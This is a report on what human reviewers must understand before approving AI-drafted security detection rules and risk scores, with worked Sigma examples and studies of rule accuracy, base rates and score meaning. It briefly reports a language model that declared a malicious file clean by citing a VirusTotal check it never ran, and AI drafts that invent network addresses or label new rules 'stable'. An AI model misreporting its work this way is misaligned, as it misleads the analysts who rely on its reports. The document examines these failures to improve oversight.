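# What human reviewers must understand before approving AI-generated security rules and risk scores

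## What is being approved and what approval sets in motion

Computers and networks record what happens on them, such as which programs started, who logged in and from where, and which files changed. Security software checks these records against detection rules, which are written conditions. When a record meets a condition, the software raises an alert or takes an action such as blocking a program. Organisations also use risk scores, which are numbers that a model assigns to a person, account, machine, event or software flaw to show how likely or how serious a bad outcome is. Specialists used to write the rules and build the scoring models. Language models can now draft both, and organisations that use them for this often require a person, the reviewer, to approve the result before it takes effect.

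The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches for attacks and handles alerts. Its central tool is usually a security information and event management system (SIEM), which gathers logs from across the organisation and runs rules on them. Junior analysts look at each alert first and either close it or pass it to more senior analysts, who investigate. The most experienced analysts look for attackers that no rule has matched. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports of large organisations that take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day and run hundreds to thousands of rules on them. Very few of the resulting alerts come from attacks. In one large SOC, about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. That figure comes from a single site, but nobody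 disputes that analysts spend much of their shifts on false alerts, which are triggered by harmless activity.

### One rule and one score

Much of the research on AI-drafted rules uses Sigma, a public format that can be converted into the query languages of different SIEM products. The example below is shortened from *Suspicious Microsoft Office Child Process* (2018), a rule by Roth, Neis and colleagues. It looks for an office program that starts a command shell, which lets text commands control the computer. Word rarely needs to start a shell, but an attacker's code hidden in a document often does so to run further commands.

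```yaml
title: Office program starts a command shell
logsource:
    product: windows
    category: process_creation
detection:
    office_parent:
        ParentImage|endswith:
            - '\WINWORD.EXE'
            - '\EXCEL.EXE'
    shell_child:
        Image|endswith:
            - '\cmd.exe'
            - '\powershell.exe'
    condition: office_parent and shell_child
level: high
```

The `logsource` lines specify which records to search, in this case those Windows writes each time a program starts. `office_parent` matches when Word or Excel started the program, `shell_child` matches when the new program is one of two shells, and `condition` requires both. `level` is the author's view of how serious a match is.

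Even a newcomer can predict some of the rule's failures from these lines. A finance department whose spreadsheets run a small script each morning will set it off daily. An attacker who has Word start some other program, which then opens the shell, will not set it off. The published version catches some of these indirect attacks. It lists ten office programs and several dozen programs they might start, and it also matches anything an office program starts from a handful of suspicious folders. One of those folders, AppData, also holds plenty of ordinary software, so including it can cause more false alerts. The published rule lists the known causes of false alerts only as "Unknown".

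The security company Elastic maintains a rule for much the same behaviour, *Suspicious MS Office Child Process*, with a severity of "medium" and a risk score of 47 out of 100. Roth and colleagues chose "high", so two groups of specialists ranked the behaviour differently. Elastic's score is also fixed, so every alert from the rule carries a 47, whether the laptop belongs to an intern or to the head of payroll.

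Other scores vary with the case. Suppose a model takes an account's login times, locations and recent alerts and returns a score of 82. The effect depends on the threshold, the score at or above which an action follows. The software locks the account if the threshold is 80 but takes no action if it is 90.

### From threat report to alert

A rule often starts from a threat report, an investigator's account of what attackers did in a particular break-in. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Texts to Rules*, built a system called SIGMERGE that turns such reports into Sigma rules. In one example, the report describes intruders who used PowerShell, a Windows command shell, to run `Uninstall-WindowsFeature` against part of the built-in antivirus. SIGMERGE first extracts the command and matches it to an entry in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. It then uses reference databases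 on software weaknesses and defences to help describe what the attackers were trying to do. Finally, it drafts a rule from the command and the description. The rule looks for PowerShell, the text "Windows-Defender", and either `Uninstall-WindowsFeature` or `Remove-WindowsFeature`. It includes the second name, which wasn't in the report, because both names do the same job and a rule with only the first would have missed attackers who typed the second.

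A rule can also start from a sample of the attack itself. Chris Botelho, an engineer at the security company LimaCharlie, had the AI model Claude analyse a piece of malware and write eight rules from the analysis. Botelho (2026) reports in *Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2* that four of the eight did not fire when the malware ran in a test machine. After Claude investigated and rewrote those four, all eight fired. This is one vendor's exercise with one sample, but it shows that a rule can look finished and still miss the malware it was written to detect.

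The next step is a syntax check, which tests whether the file parses, has the required parts, and converts into a query the SIEM can run. Software does this easily, but passing is little evidence that the rule works. In ten case studies by Cai and colleagues, all ten rules were valid, but only eight detected the attack. One of the failed rules had conditions too strict to match. The other was for an attack that depended on a particular environment and that the researchers could not fully reproduce, so its failure is weaker evidence against the rule. *Sigma-Hunter* (Davaslioglu and Kompella, 2026) describes a rule that was too broad. A general-purpose model was asked to detect the download tool curl reading files on the local machine. It wrote a valid rule that looked for `file:///` in the command line but did not require curl, so any unrelated program using the same kind of address would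 match.

A third kind of gap is between what the analyst requests and what the query detects. In Elastic Security Labs' *From plain English to production rule*, an analyst asks for a rule on stolen passwords that detects this sequence: at least three failed logins, a failed second-factor check, a successful login, and then a grant of privileges or a policy change. The AI returns a query that runs, but as the walkthrough describes it, the query counts four kinds of event for each user and address and requires all four to be present, without checking their order. The AI also expanded the last category to six actions, including a change to the account's profile. A legitimate user with a new phone who mistypes their password, fails the second check, gets in and updates their profile would seem to match. The rule may still be a good one, but it differs from the analyst's request in ways that a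 syntax check won't reveal.

Google Cloud's *Use the Detection Engineering Agent* describes an AI agent that generates simulated log records of the attack, runs the existing rules over them, and drafts a new rule only where none matches. The user then approves or rejects each draft, and the rule is created only if the user approves it. Mars Security, a competitor, first runs the proposed rule over stored past data, which is called a replay test. According to Help Net Security's *Mars Security brings threat intelligence to detection in real time* (2026), the reviewer sees how many events the rule would have matched in the previous 30 days and how many of those would have been false alerts. Clicking "Accept Rule" then puts the rule live, and clicking "Dismiss" clears it.

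Once a reviewer approves the rule, the SIEM runs it continuously on incoming data. An analyst who gets an alert from it six months later may never have seen the threat report or the draft. The rule stays active until someone removes it, even as attackers change their methods. Splunk, for example, withdrew *Winword Spawning Cmd*, an older rule for detecting Word starting a command shell, saying it no longer effectively identified that activity, and replaced it with a broader rule.

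### How far AI drafting has come

The research systems of 2026 produce usable drafts in seconds. SIGMERGE, which runs on a small 1.7-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 seconds per case, and the maintainers of the official Sigma collection accepted four of its rules. Cai and colleagues also tested their ten rules against 200 reworded versions of the attacks and 600 harmless commands. The rules missed 12.0% of the attacks and wrongly matched 7.17% of the harmless commands. Because the harmless commands were deliberately chosen to look suspicious, the second figure does not predict the false-alert rate on an ordinary day. The researchers still require a human to inspect every rule before it goes live.

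Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues (2026), in *From Threat Intelligence to Detection*, present AutoSigma, which uses the closest existing rule as a template and has a second language model criticise the draft over several rounds. They count a rule as valid if it compiles and matches at least one relevant malicious event. On reports about one hacking group, every rule from the cloud-hosted models was valid, as were 76.2% of those from a smaller local model. Without the critic, only 85% to 88% of the cloud models' rules were valid. The reviewer should probably notice the volume of drafts, since five reports produced 111 rules with one cloud model and 124 with another, or more than twenty per report. Some rules also go beyond the source. From a report that listed eight attack techniques, one version produced rules for sixteen. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues see this as a strength, and it may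 well be one, but a reviewer cannot check the extra rules by rereading the report. Trials on live alert streams remain future work.

Sigma-Hunter is a 7-billion-parameter language model that runs without an internet connection. Davaslioglu and Kompella trained it on examples from a pool of 3,635 published rules. It scored 8.17 out of 10 for overall quality, compared with 4.61 before that training and 7.88 for the best general-purpose language model in the comparison. That general-purpose model also did the grading, and judgement by human experts is a separate and harder test.

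Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* benchmark tests the whole job, from reading the report to producing a working query. Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) staged real attacks on isolated machines, kept the logs, and gave 16 model configurations 50 tasks each. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1, including 0.372 of the 0.65 marks available for the quality of the final rule. Microsoft later tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, which raised the top score to 0.685. Newer models have appeared since, so these scores are best read as a lower bound on the best current performance.

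Companies are already releasing AI tools that write detection rules, although the benchmarks are still incomplete. Elastic sells a tool that drafts rules from plain English. Prophet Security (2026) put its AI Detection Engineer on general sale in July, and the automation company Swimlane announced AI-assisted rule writing in October (Help Net Security, *Swimlane connects custom detections to AI-led investigation and response*, 2026). Google's agent was still in preview in June. That month, Ramsey and Chakravarty's *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (2026) described an audit of Google's own defences against a recent attack that spread through Axios, a widely used software component. Existing rules matched the middle of the attack but missed its entry point and final stage. The agent then helped engineers write rules for the gaps.

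How much a human decides is less settled than the word "approval" suggests. In April, *Google Cloud on the road to autonomous SecOps* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Google's agent installs new rules automatically, but Google's documentation says the user approves each draft. The documentation is the better guide to the current product. Prophet lets each customer choose how much autonomy the AI gets, so at some sites human review may be a setting that someone can switch off.

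### A rule, a scoring model, a single score

People use the one word "approve" for three quite different decisions.

When a reviewer approves a rule, the software applies that decision to every event from then on, so even a tiny error rate matters. At ten billion events a day, a rule that wrongly matches one harmless event in a hundred million produces a hundred false alerts daily, and it is only one rule among perhaps a thousand. If the rule blocks programs instead of raising alerts, the same mistake stops work across the organisation at once. A rule that is too narrow misses attacks, and this is hard to notice because a week with missed attacks can produce as few alerts as a week with none. To judge a rule, the reviewer needs to know what the logs record, how attackers vary their methods, and above all what is normal in this organisation. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a command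 that deletes everything in a temporary log folder may be routine housekeeping or the destruction of evidence.

A scoring model and its threshold together form a policy for a whole population, so a reviewer needs more than a good knowledge of attackers to judge them. The reviewer also needs to know which cases the developers used to build the model, how often its scores turn out right, what harm each kind of mistake does, and how many flagged cases the team can handle. Errors affect everyone who shares some feature. If a hospital's model treats logins at 3 a.m. as suspicious, it will give all the night nurses high scores every week. Lowering the threshold by five points might double the number of locked accounts, even if the model stays the same. Examining one nurse's score closely would not reveal either problem.

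For a single risk score, the useful knowledge is about the particular case, such as whether the person is travelling or whether the IT department ran a test on that machine this morning. The main reason to have a human reviewer is that they may know things the model was never given. A mistake locks out one employee or leaves one intruder inside, but it can also affect later alerts. Ndichu and colleagues describe how analysts' feedback is used to filter future alerts and tune rules, and Prophet Security sells a product that tunes rules from completed investigations. If an analyst wrongly closes an attack as harmless, that decision could help loosen the rule that detected it.

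Careful review of individual cases cannot make up for careless approval of a rule or threshold, because the analyst sees only the cases that the rule matched or the threshold let through. A single approval can also cover both a rule and a scoring model. In Elastic Security Labs' *Supercharge Your SOC*, an AI agent writes a query that adds up suspicious traits and assigns a risk score to machines and users. The query arrives in the queue as a rule, but whoever approves it also approves a scoring model. Checking that the query runs and matches the attack does not test the scoring.

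### How approval goes wrong

Over-reliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Language models make this easy because their wrong answers read as well as their correct ones. Elastic Security Labs' *Evaluating LLMs for SOC automation* describes a model that declares a malicious file clean, citing a result from VirusTotal, a file-checking service it never queried. Workload also contributes to over-reliance. Ndichu and colleagues list over-reliance on severity scores among the habits that analysts fall into under a constant stream of poor alerts.

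Under-reliance is the reverse error, where a reviewer rejects a correct output. It draws less attention because dismissing a good rule leaves only a gap in coverage. An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change what the AI proposed. Overrides are not good in themselves, since a reviewer who overrides half the drafts may be careful or may just dislike the tool.

An approval can turn out to be right even if nobody checked it. Review is genuine when its outcome depends on the reviewer's own check, so that a fault within the reviewer's remit would probably have stopped the approval. In unexplained acceptance, the reviewer can give no reason for the approval except that the AI proposed it. Someone who clicks "Accept Rule" without reading will still approve excellent rules most of the time if the drafting system is good. A colleague may read every line of the office rule above, replay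 it over 30 days of logs, find no false alerts and approve it, only for it to fire on every machine in the finance department when the quarterly accounts script runs. Judging these reviewers by outcomes would favor the first, although only the second checked the rule. Telling them apart requires a test of the reviewing itself, such as placing a known error in the queue to see who stops it.

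## What a reviewer must understand about a detection rule

The careful reviewer who replayed the office rule over 30 days of logs still missed the script that the finance department runs each quarter. Rereading the rule would not have revealed the script, because the rule doesn't mention finance, but a phone call to the department might have.

Practitioners have tried to write down what an approver needs to know. Palantir's *Alerting Detection Strategy Framework* (2017) presents the template that the data-analysis company's security team fills in for each new alert. Before the team had a template, alerts went live without documentation or peer review, and some earned such a poor reputation that analysts stopped caring about them. An engineer must complete all nine sections of the template before a rule goes live. By contrast, the Sigma rule format requires only a title, a log source and detection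 conditions, according to SigmaHQ's *Sigma Rules*, the documentation of a software library that reads the format.

| What the approver should be able to answer | Where a Sigma file covers it | Where Palantir's template covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Which behaviour does the rule target? | Title; optional description and tags | Goal, Categorization |
| Do the logs and fields it needs exist here? | Log source, by general category only | Technical Context, Blind Spots and Assumptions |
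| What does each condition and exclusion do? | Detection | Strategy Abstract |
| Which harmless activity also matches? | Optional list of false positives | False Positives |
| Which variants of the attack does it miss? | No standard field | Blind Spots and Assumptions |
| What happens on a match? | Optional level | Priority, Response |
| Who maintains it? | Optional author | No section |

Palantir's ninth section, Validation, describes how to trigger the rule on purpose. Neither format has a place to record who will maintain the rule. Sigma's author field names whoever wrote it, which is little help if a language model did. Palantir's template is the better list of what a reviewer needs to know, but a language model can fill in all nine sections in seconds, and the text will look plausible whether or not anyone has checked it. At Palantir, a colleague approved the finished page by attaching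 a "Like" to it, and the value of that approval depended on what the colleague had done beforehand.

### The target and the logs

The office rule is meant to catch malicious documents, but it only detects that Word or Excel started one of two programs. Treating this as a sign of an attack requires an inference, and the reviewer should be able to explain why it holds. An example in the documentation of Wazuh, an open-source monitoring product, requires a larger inference. The rule searches the logs of Python applications for four names of database errors, such as "DataError", and carries the ATT&CK label for attacks on public-facing applications. Attackers who probe a database do cause errors like these, but so do programmers' mistakes, and the only harmless cause the rule lists is "Application bugs". A reviewer may still want the rule, as long as everyone understands that it detects database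 errors, a few of which will turn out to be attacks.

The reviewer also needs to know whether the organisation records the events the rule relies on. Windows can record a program's start in its own security log or through Sysmon, a separate Microsoft monitoring tool, and the line `category: process_creation` doesn't specify which. *Demystifying SIGMA Log Sources* (2023), published by Nextron Systems, a company that helps maintain the public Sigma collection, warns that people who deploy Sigma rules often overlook the Windows audit settings that determine whether the computer records these events.

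A rule can also fail because products name fields differently. Velociraptor's *Detection Engineering* (2024) gives the example of Sigma's `CommandLine`, which becomes `process.command_line` in Elastic's naming scheme. Each field must therefore be translated for each product. If the translation has no entry for `ParentImage`, or if the machines don't record which program started which, the office rule will load without errors but never match, and it will run for years without raising an alert.

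To check this, the reviewer needs only one recent record, from the kind of machine the rule should protect, in which both fields hold a value. Nextron Systems published a script that reads a folder of Sigma rules and lists the log settings they depend on. In its worked examples, Palantir treats the whole chain as a set of assumptions, any of which can fail: the monitoring tool is running, it records and forwards the event, and the SIEM indexes it.

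### Conditions and exclusions

If the last line of the office rule used `or` instead of `and`, the rule would fire every time an administrator opened a shell. The backslash in `\cmd.exe` limits the match to files with exactly that name, so the rule excludes a harmless program called `mycmd.exe` but also misses a copy of the shell that an attacker has renamed.

Exclusions deserve more suspicion than conditions, since each one is a standing order to ignore something. Suppose, to invent a case, that someone tells the AI about the finance script and it proposes this addition:

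```yaml
    finance_script:
        CommandLine|contains: 'quarterly'
    condition: office_parent and shell_child and not finance_script
```

The exclusion stops the false alerts from finance, but it also stops every alert on a shell whose command line contains the word "quarterly", on any machine in the company. An attacker chooses what goes into that command line, so they can add the word to avoid an alert. A tighter exclusion would name Excel, the script's full path and the finance machines. Even then, the reviewer should find out who can edit the script, because the rule won't alert on whatever that person adds to it.

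### Harmless matches and the base rate

Reviewers tend to think about error rates as percentages, and percentages mislead badly when attacks are rare. The share of events that are attacks is called the base rate. Take some invented figures. An organisation records 2,000,000 events a day, of which two are real attacks. A proposed rule catches 80% of attacks and wrongly matches only 0.01% of harmless events. That is 200 false alerts a day and, on average, 1.6 true ones. Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is therefore

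$$\frac{1.6}{1.6 + 200} \approx 0.8\%.$$

The rule ignores 99.99% of harmless events, but more than 99% of its alerts are false. Catching both attacks every day would raise precision only to about 1%. For half the alerts to be real, false matches would have to fall from 200 a day to fewer than two, which is less than one per million events. The reviewer should therefore ask how many false alerts to expect per day at this organisation's event volume, and who will read them.

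Small tests can't show how often a rule will raise false alerts. Cai and colleagues tried their rules on 600 harmless commands. If those had been a random sample of the day's events, a rule with a false-match rate of 0.01% would have had a 94% chance of raising no false alerts. Replaying a rule over stored logs tests it on far more events, but only those from the period the logs cover.

Real SOCs look much like the invented one. In *Ruling the Rules*, Vermeer, van Eeten and Hernandez Ganan (2022) studied more than 130,000 rules and 62 million alerts, using the live rules of a company that monitors networks for other organisations. Only 1.2% of the alerts merited closer investigation. Of the cases that became incidents, analysts labelled 16% as false positives, and just 9% carried significant risk to the client. A minority of rules produced most of the alerts, so each approval matters more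 than the rule's share of the collection would suggest. Vermeer and van Eeten advise making rules as specific as possible.

A noisy rule can still be useful. SigmaHQ keeps a separate class of "threat hunting" rules, which are broader and give an analyst somewhere to start looking. A hunter can look through two hundred matches when time allows, but two hundred alerts are far too many if someone must close each one. Under Palantir's template, a rule meant for alerting may have to be broken up, rewritten or discarded if the engineer can't get the false positives down. The template's False Positives section should also list causes particular to the organisation, which is where an AI draft is likely to be weakest. "Administrative scripts" would be a safe guess at almost any company, but it takes someone who knows the organisation to name "the quarterly accounts script on the finance machines".

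### The attacks it misses

People who write rules are poor at anticipating the attacks their rules will miss. In *How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026), 60 people, mostly cybersecurity master's students, wrote rules for Suricata, a program that checks network traffic. Three specialists from a commercial SOC did the same exercises for comparison. Participants got a recording of an attack and could submit rules as often as they liked. After each attempt, they saw whether the rule had detected the recorded attack and whether it had raised false alarms on a sample of harmless traffic. The researchers also tested every rule on hidden recordings of newer or rarer versions of the attack, and on more harmless traffic.

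The participants produced 3,146 valid rules. Across all the exercises, the rules' precision averaged 0.84, but on average they caught only 59% of the attack recordings. The specialists' rules caught 65%. Two published rules for one of the attacks caught 67%, and a published rule for another caught 25%, so inexperience doesn't explain many of the misses. About half the participants never improved a rule after it had passed the visible tests. Those who tried mostly failed to improve its results on the hidden tests, and sometimes made them worse. The competition may have encouraged some of this, since a live leaderboard showed scores on the visible tests and people could earn more by moving on. But engineers with a queue of rules to write face a similar temptation to move on.

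Attackers sometimes look for a web page, made by a function called `phpinfo`, that reveals how a server is set up. One exercise compared two rules for detecting this. The weaker rule looks for `/phpinfo.` in the address that the visitor requests. It misses attackers who encode the address differently and servers where the page has another name, and it also fires on requests that failed. The better rule looks for "phpinfo" near the title of the page that the server sends back. This works better because attackers control the wording of the request but have much less control over what the server returns. On a combined measure of precision and coverage, the better rule scored a perfect 1.0 and the weaker one scored 0.56.

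That advice comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025), which drew six design principles from the rules in use at a commercial SOC and from interviews with experienced rule designers. Knowing the principles is apparently not enough to improve detection. Half of the participants in *How It's Made* received extra instruction on them, and their rules followed the principles slightly better than the other participants' rules but detected attacks no better.

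The reviewer can likewise ask of each condition in the office rule whether the attacker could change it and still succeed. An attacker can easily rename the shell or use a different program to run commands. Making a malicious document work without any office program starting anything is harder, which is a reason to prefer the broader published rule, even though it produces more false alerts. A single rule is unlikely to cover a whole technique anyway. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATT&CK now lists 691 detection strategies for company networks and 1,739 "analytics", the more concrete checks that carry them out. That is about two and a half checks per strategy, partly because different operating systems need separate checks.

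Teuwen and colleagues also found rules that could not catch anything because they had the traffic direction backwards, contained a small error in a text pattern, or searched a web page without first setting Suricata to unpack it. These rules raised no false alerts, so they had perfect precision under the study's scoring. A reviewer who looks only for false alerts will approve such a rule.

Automated drafting systems test for this. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) describes a system that accepts a Suricata rule only if it loads, fires on a recording of the malware and doesn't fire on harmless traffic, which removes rules that never fire. But a match in a malware recording doesn't prove that the matched traffic was malicious, since infected machines also produce ordinary traffic. The workshop participants' rules also passed tests on the available recording. The reviewer adds to these tests by thinking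 of a version of the attack that isn't in the recording.

### After a match

A rule's severity level combines how bad the attack would be with how likely the alert is to be real. *Rule Severity*, from the email security company Sublime Security, describes this as "confidence-weighted impact". A "high" on an AI-drafted rule may reflect only how bad the attack would be. The model can get that from the threat report, but without a company's logs it can't estimate how often the rule will misfire there.

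The reviewer must also know whether a match only notifies someone or also triggers an automatic action. The *Sigma* chapter of the ASGARD manual explains that ASGARD, a console for managing security software across many machines, lets an administrator set each rule's response to "simulated" or "active". With the invented rule from the base-rate example, a simulated response would each day add 200 unnecessary log entries, while an active one would stop 200 harmless programs. The default for a set of rules can also apply to responses added by a later update, so a reviewer who approves a rule without checking the default may also be approving an automatic action.

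If the match raises an alert, an analyst has to decide what to do with it, and the rule can include guidance for that decision. One of Palantir's examples covers changes to the settings that Windows loads at startup. The alert is high priority if someone has turned off integrity checks, and medium if the only change is a setting that Microsoft's preview programme switches on. The writer knew why employees trigger the rule, so in the second case the guidance is to compare the machine's version of Windows with the public preview versions, then help the user go back to a stable one.

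Approval may well be the last time anyone reads a rule's conditions closely. Vermeer and van Eeten found that most rules are never modified and that few are deleted, apart from periodic purges of some collections. *Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 17 professionals about how rules come into use and what happens to them afterwards. SOCs commonly switch off noisy rules from outside suppliers, and they rarely send false alerts back to an engineer who could repair the rule.

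The reviewer should know who will be responsible for the rule next year and when it will next be reviewed, and have some idea of what would make it obsolete, such as a change of logging software. The reviewer should also check the status field. In VirusTotal's *Sigma rules matched in Sigma analyses*, "stable" refers to rules that have run in production for a couple of months, but a language model trained on thousands of published rules can easily write "stable" on a rule it has just generated.

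### Specialists reviewing AI drafts

In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) studied how well working specialists and academics find these faults in AI-drafted rules. They first built a drafting system from the common parts of 11 published ones, ten of which had no mechanism for human feedback. The system gave a language model a description of a network and the known flaws in its machines, and in some runs also published code for exploiting those flaws. The model then wrote rules for Snort, a network monitor similar to Suricata, and a syntax checker sent invalid rules back for correction.

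The researchers tried 27 open models and obtained 2,871 candidate rules, of which 1,863 (65%) compiled. Nine of the models, most of them very small, never produced a rule that compiled, while the best large ones reached about 90% on some networks. More than half of the valid rules had needed correction first. Supplying the exploit code raised the average share of valid rules from 67% to 75%, but it also raised the share containing obvious inventions, such as addresses that didn't exist in the network described, from 2.8% to 12.9%.

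For the human review, the researchers contacted 137 people and analysed the answers of ten. The ten included two professors, a doctoral student and one person with the job title of detection engineer. Four had about a year's experience. The reviewers saw only rules from DeepSeek-R1 70B, which had ranked best overall, and the researchers had already removed rules with obvious fabrications or bad explanations. Each reviewer saw a rule beside a map of the network and its known flaws, decided whether to adopt the rule, and rated their confidence.

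They judged 37.5% of the rules positively. When the question was whether they would be confident deploying a rule as it stood, they answered "no" more than 70% of the time, and they put the effort of repairing the rejected ones at 4.25 out of 5 on average. Several of the faults map directly onto the questions in the table:

- One rule watched port 22, the usual network port for remote logins, although the program it was meant to protect used port 2222.
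- Another matched Windows file-sharing traffic, but its message told the analyst that someone was guessing remote-login passwords.
- A rule that counted repeated connections lacked the setting that determines whose connections to count.
- A byte pattern was so general that ordinary file transfers would have set it off.

A syntax checker would not have caught the wrong port or the wrong message. The wrong message is perhaps the worst of these faults, because the rule could fire on a real attack and still send the analyst to investigate a different one. One reviewer could not tell where the text in a rule's main condition had come from. The source of such text is worth checking in any AI draft, because the model may have made it up if it does not appear in the threat report, the exploit code or the logs.

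On the smallest network, with five machines, reviewers found faults easily whatever their experience. They marked rules as wrong 70% of the time, with an average confidence of 4 out of 5. On larger networks, with up to 18 machines, their comments became more hesitant and often addressed only part of a rule. One reviewer with a year's experience correctly confirmed that the text being matched was valid, but this didn't show whether the rule would work. The four reviewers with at least three years' experience kept finding specific errors. Di Filippo and colleagues conclude that less experienced reviewers struggle as the context grows.

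I would expect this to be right, but the numbers behind it are thin.

The four experienced reviewers rejected 11 of 16 rules (69%). The published percentages imply that the other six rejected about 14 of 24 (58%). The study also doesn't report testing these rules on attack traffic, which could show whose verdicts were correct, so the case rests mainly on the quality of the comments.

It also fits poorly with *How It's Made*, where experience made no significant difference to the rules people wrote. The results may differ because the workshop participants had tests that showed them when a rule failed, whereas the reviewers had to find the fault by reading. Experience may matter more when there are no tests to run, but this is a guess, because one study had only three specialists and the other had four.

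The drafts came with plain-language explanations, and reviewers rated how much these helped them understand the rules. The average rating out of 5 was 3.1 for the smallest network and 3.0 for the other two. Nobody tested whether the explanations improved understanding or helped anyone catch a fault, and a reader can find an explanation helpful even when it misdescribes the rule.

The 37.5% figure is a poor guide to how reviewers would judge today's drafts. The best current models are well ahead of the one that wrote these rules and would probably do better, but the rules were also filtered beforehand, which made the sample look better than the system's raw output. The same kinds of fault are likely to persist even if the rate changes. A stronger model will know more about network protocols, but someone will still have to tell it which program runs on which port.

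On average, the reviewers rated their trust in letting the system deploy its own rules at 2 out of 5. Most also thought that if an expert approves an AI-drafted rule that later misses an attack, the expert is mainly responsible.

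## What a reviewer must understand about a risk score

A reviewer can read a detection rule, but a risk score usually comes as a number with no explanation. The account score of 82 in the earlier example could be an 82% probability that an intruder is using the account, a percentile (the account looks riskier than 82% of the others, nearly all of which may be safe), or a total of points from alerts. The difference matters because a threshold of 80 would lock a fifth of all accounts if the score is a percentile, but probably very few if it is an accurate probability.

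### Severity and probability

FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains two scores for published software flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. A scorer judges eight features of the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and how much data it exposes, and a fixed formula turns those judgements into a Base score. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) distributes CVSS scores but warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

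CVSS and EPSS can rank the same flaws in opposite orders. CMS's *Assessing vulnerability risks with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2023), a guide from the US agency that runs public health insurance, lists flaws in a deliberately insecure practice application. One flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 has only a 0.08% probability of exploitation, while another with a CVSS score of 7.4 has a probability of about 1%, more than ten times as high.

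EPSS provides a percentile as well as a probability, and GitHub (2024) displays both. The two are easy to confuse, but a flaw with a low probability can have a high percentile because most flaws have tiny probabilities. In one of CMS's examples, 95% of an organisation's 3,000 flaws have a probability below 1%, so a flaw with a 1% probability is around the 95th percentile.

The table sets out what a reviewer needs to know about any score, using these two and a behaviour score that adds up alerts.

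| What the reviewer must know | EPSS | CVSS Base score | Sum of alerts on an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and time window | An observed attempt to exploit the flaw, on any system, within 30 days | None; it rates severity | None; alerts count for a set time |
| Outcome used in training | Recorded exploitation activity | None | Usually none |
| Population | All published flaws | Flaws that someone has scored | Accounts the logs can identify |
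| Inputs and their age | Description, age, online mentions, exploit code and more; new scores daily | Eight judgements, sometimes revised | Recent alerts |
| Calibration | The makers adjust scores to match observed frequencies | Does not apply | None, unless the SOC checks past cases |
| Threshold | Each user chooses | "High" starts at 7.0, "critical" at 9.0 | The SOC chooses |
| Errors that fall on one group | Low scores for industrial equipment | High scores for flaws published without details | High totals for people whose jobs set off many rules |
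| What it leaves out | Local defences, damage | Likelihood, local conditions | Whatever no rule detects |

The time window of a risk score is easy to overlook. CMS describes a security officer who accepts the risk of a 7.4 flaw because its EPSS probability is 1%. That figure covers 30 days, but an accepted risk can stay open much longer. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, convert a 30-day probability $p$ to a yearly one with $1-(1-p)^{365/30}$. This assumes that the score stays constant, an assumption they call naive. With this formula, the officer's 1% becomes 11.5% over a year. Older records may use a different window. The 2021 version of EPSS predicted exploitation in the first 12 months after disclosure, so *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) advises storing the model version and date with every score.

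### The outcome, the population and the inputs

EPSS learns from recorded exploitation attempts. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports attempts against about 12,000 different flaws a month. A reviewer, however, cares about break-ins at their own organisation, and a recorded attempt may have failed or hit a company on another continent. An attacker who uses a flaw once against a single target may leave no record at all, in which case the model counts that flaw as unexploited. Account scores can have the same problem. If the training data consists of analysts' past verdicts, the model predicts what analysts would conclude, even if they habitually closed alerts from a noisy rule without reading them.

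The choice of outcome also affects how good a score looks. Jacobs, who helps build EPSS, measured it against the exploitation activity that EPSS itself collects. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would cover about three quarters of those exploited in the next 30 days, but would require fixing 50.7% of all flaws. Using EPSS to choose which flaws to fix gave roughly the same coverage while fixing 6%.

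In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested the scores against a different outcome, whether the US cybersecurity agency CISA later listed the flaw as known to be exploited. They reconstructed both scores as they stood 30 days after each flaw's publication and selected the top 5% of flaws by each score. Among flaws published between March and December 2025, the EPSS selection included 16 of the 40 that CISA listed within the next 180 days, and the CVSS selection included 5. For early 2026, EPSS
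 caught 3 of 11 and CVSS caught 4. The early 2026 sample is too small to settle much, and breaking ties differently could reverse the result. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were in neither selection.

Of the 1,919 flaws selected by CVSS score in the 2025 group, 1,678 came from the 3,743 that tied at 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo chose those 1,678 by publication date. An organisation that patches "the worst 5%" by CVSS is therefore choosing mostly by whatever rule its software uses to break ties, and the person approving the policy may never have seen that rule.

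A score can also be right for organisations overall but misleading for one of them. Hellsten and colleagues compared scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers struck in 2015. They found that substation equipment gets very low EPSS scores, which they attribute to the difficulty of making money from attacking it. That reasoning is sensible for attackers in general, but a power company in a war zone may face attackers who aren't after money.

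The inputs to a risk score also go out of date. One flaw, CVE-2025-68613, had an EPSS probability of 3.5% a week after publication and 63.8% at 30 days. Over the same three weeks, its CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8 because Martinuz and Ceravolo's method replaced another organisation's assessment with NVD's. CISA listed the flaw as exploited the following March. The source of a CVSS score matters more than it did because NVD, which used to score nearly every flaw, has scored only high-priority ones since April 2026 (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026, *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*).

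### A score that adds up alerts

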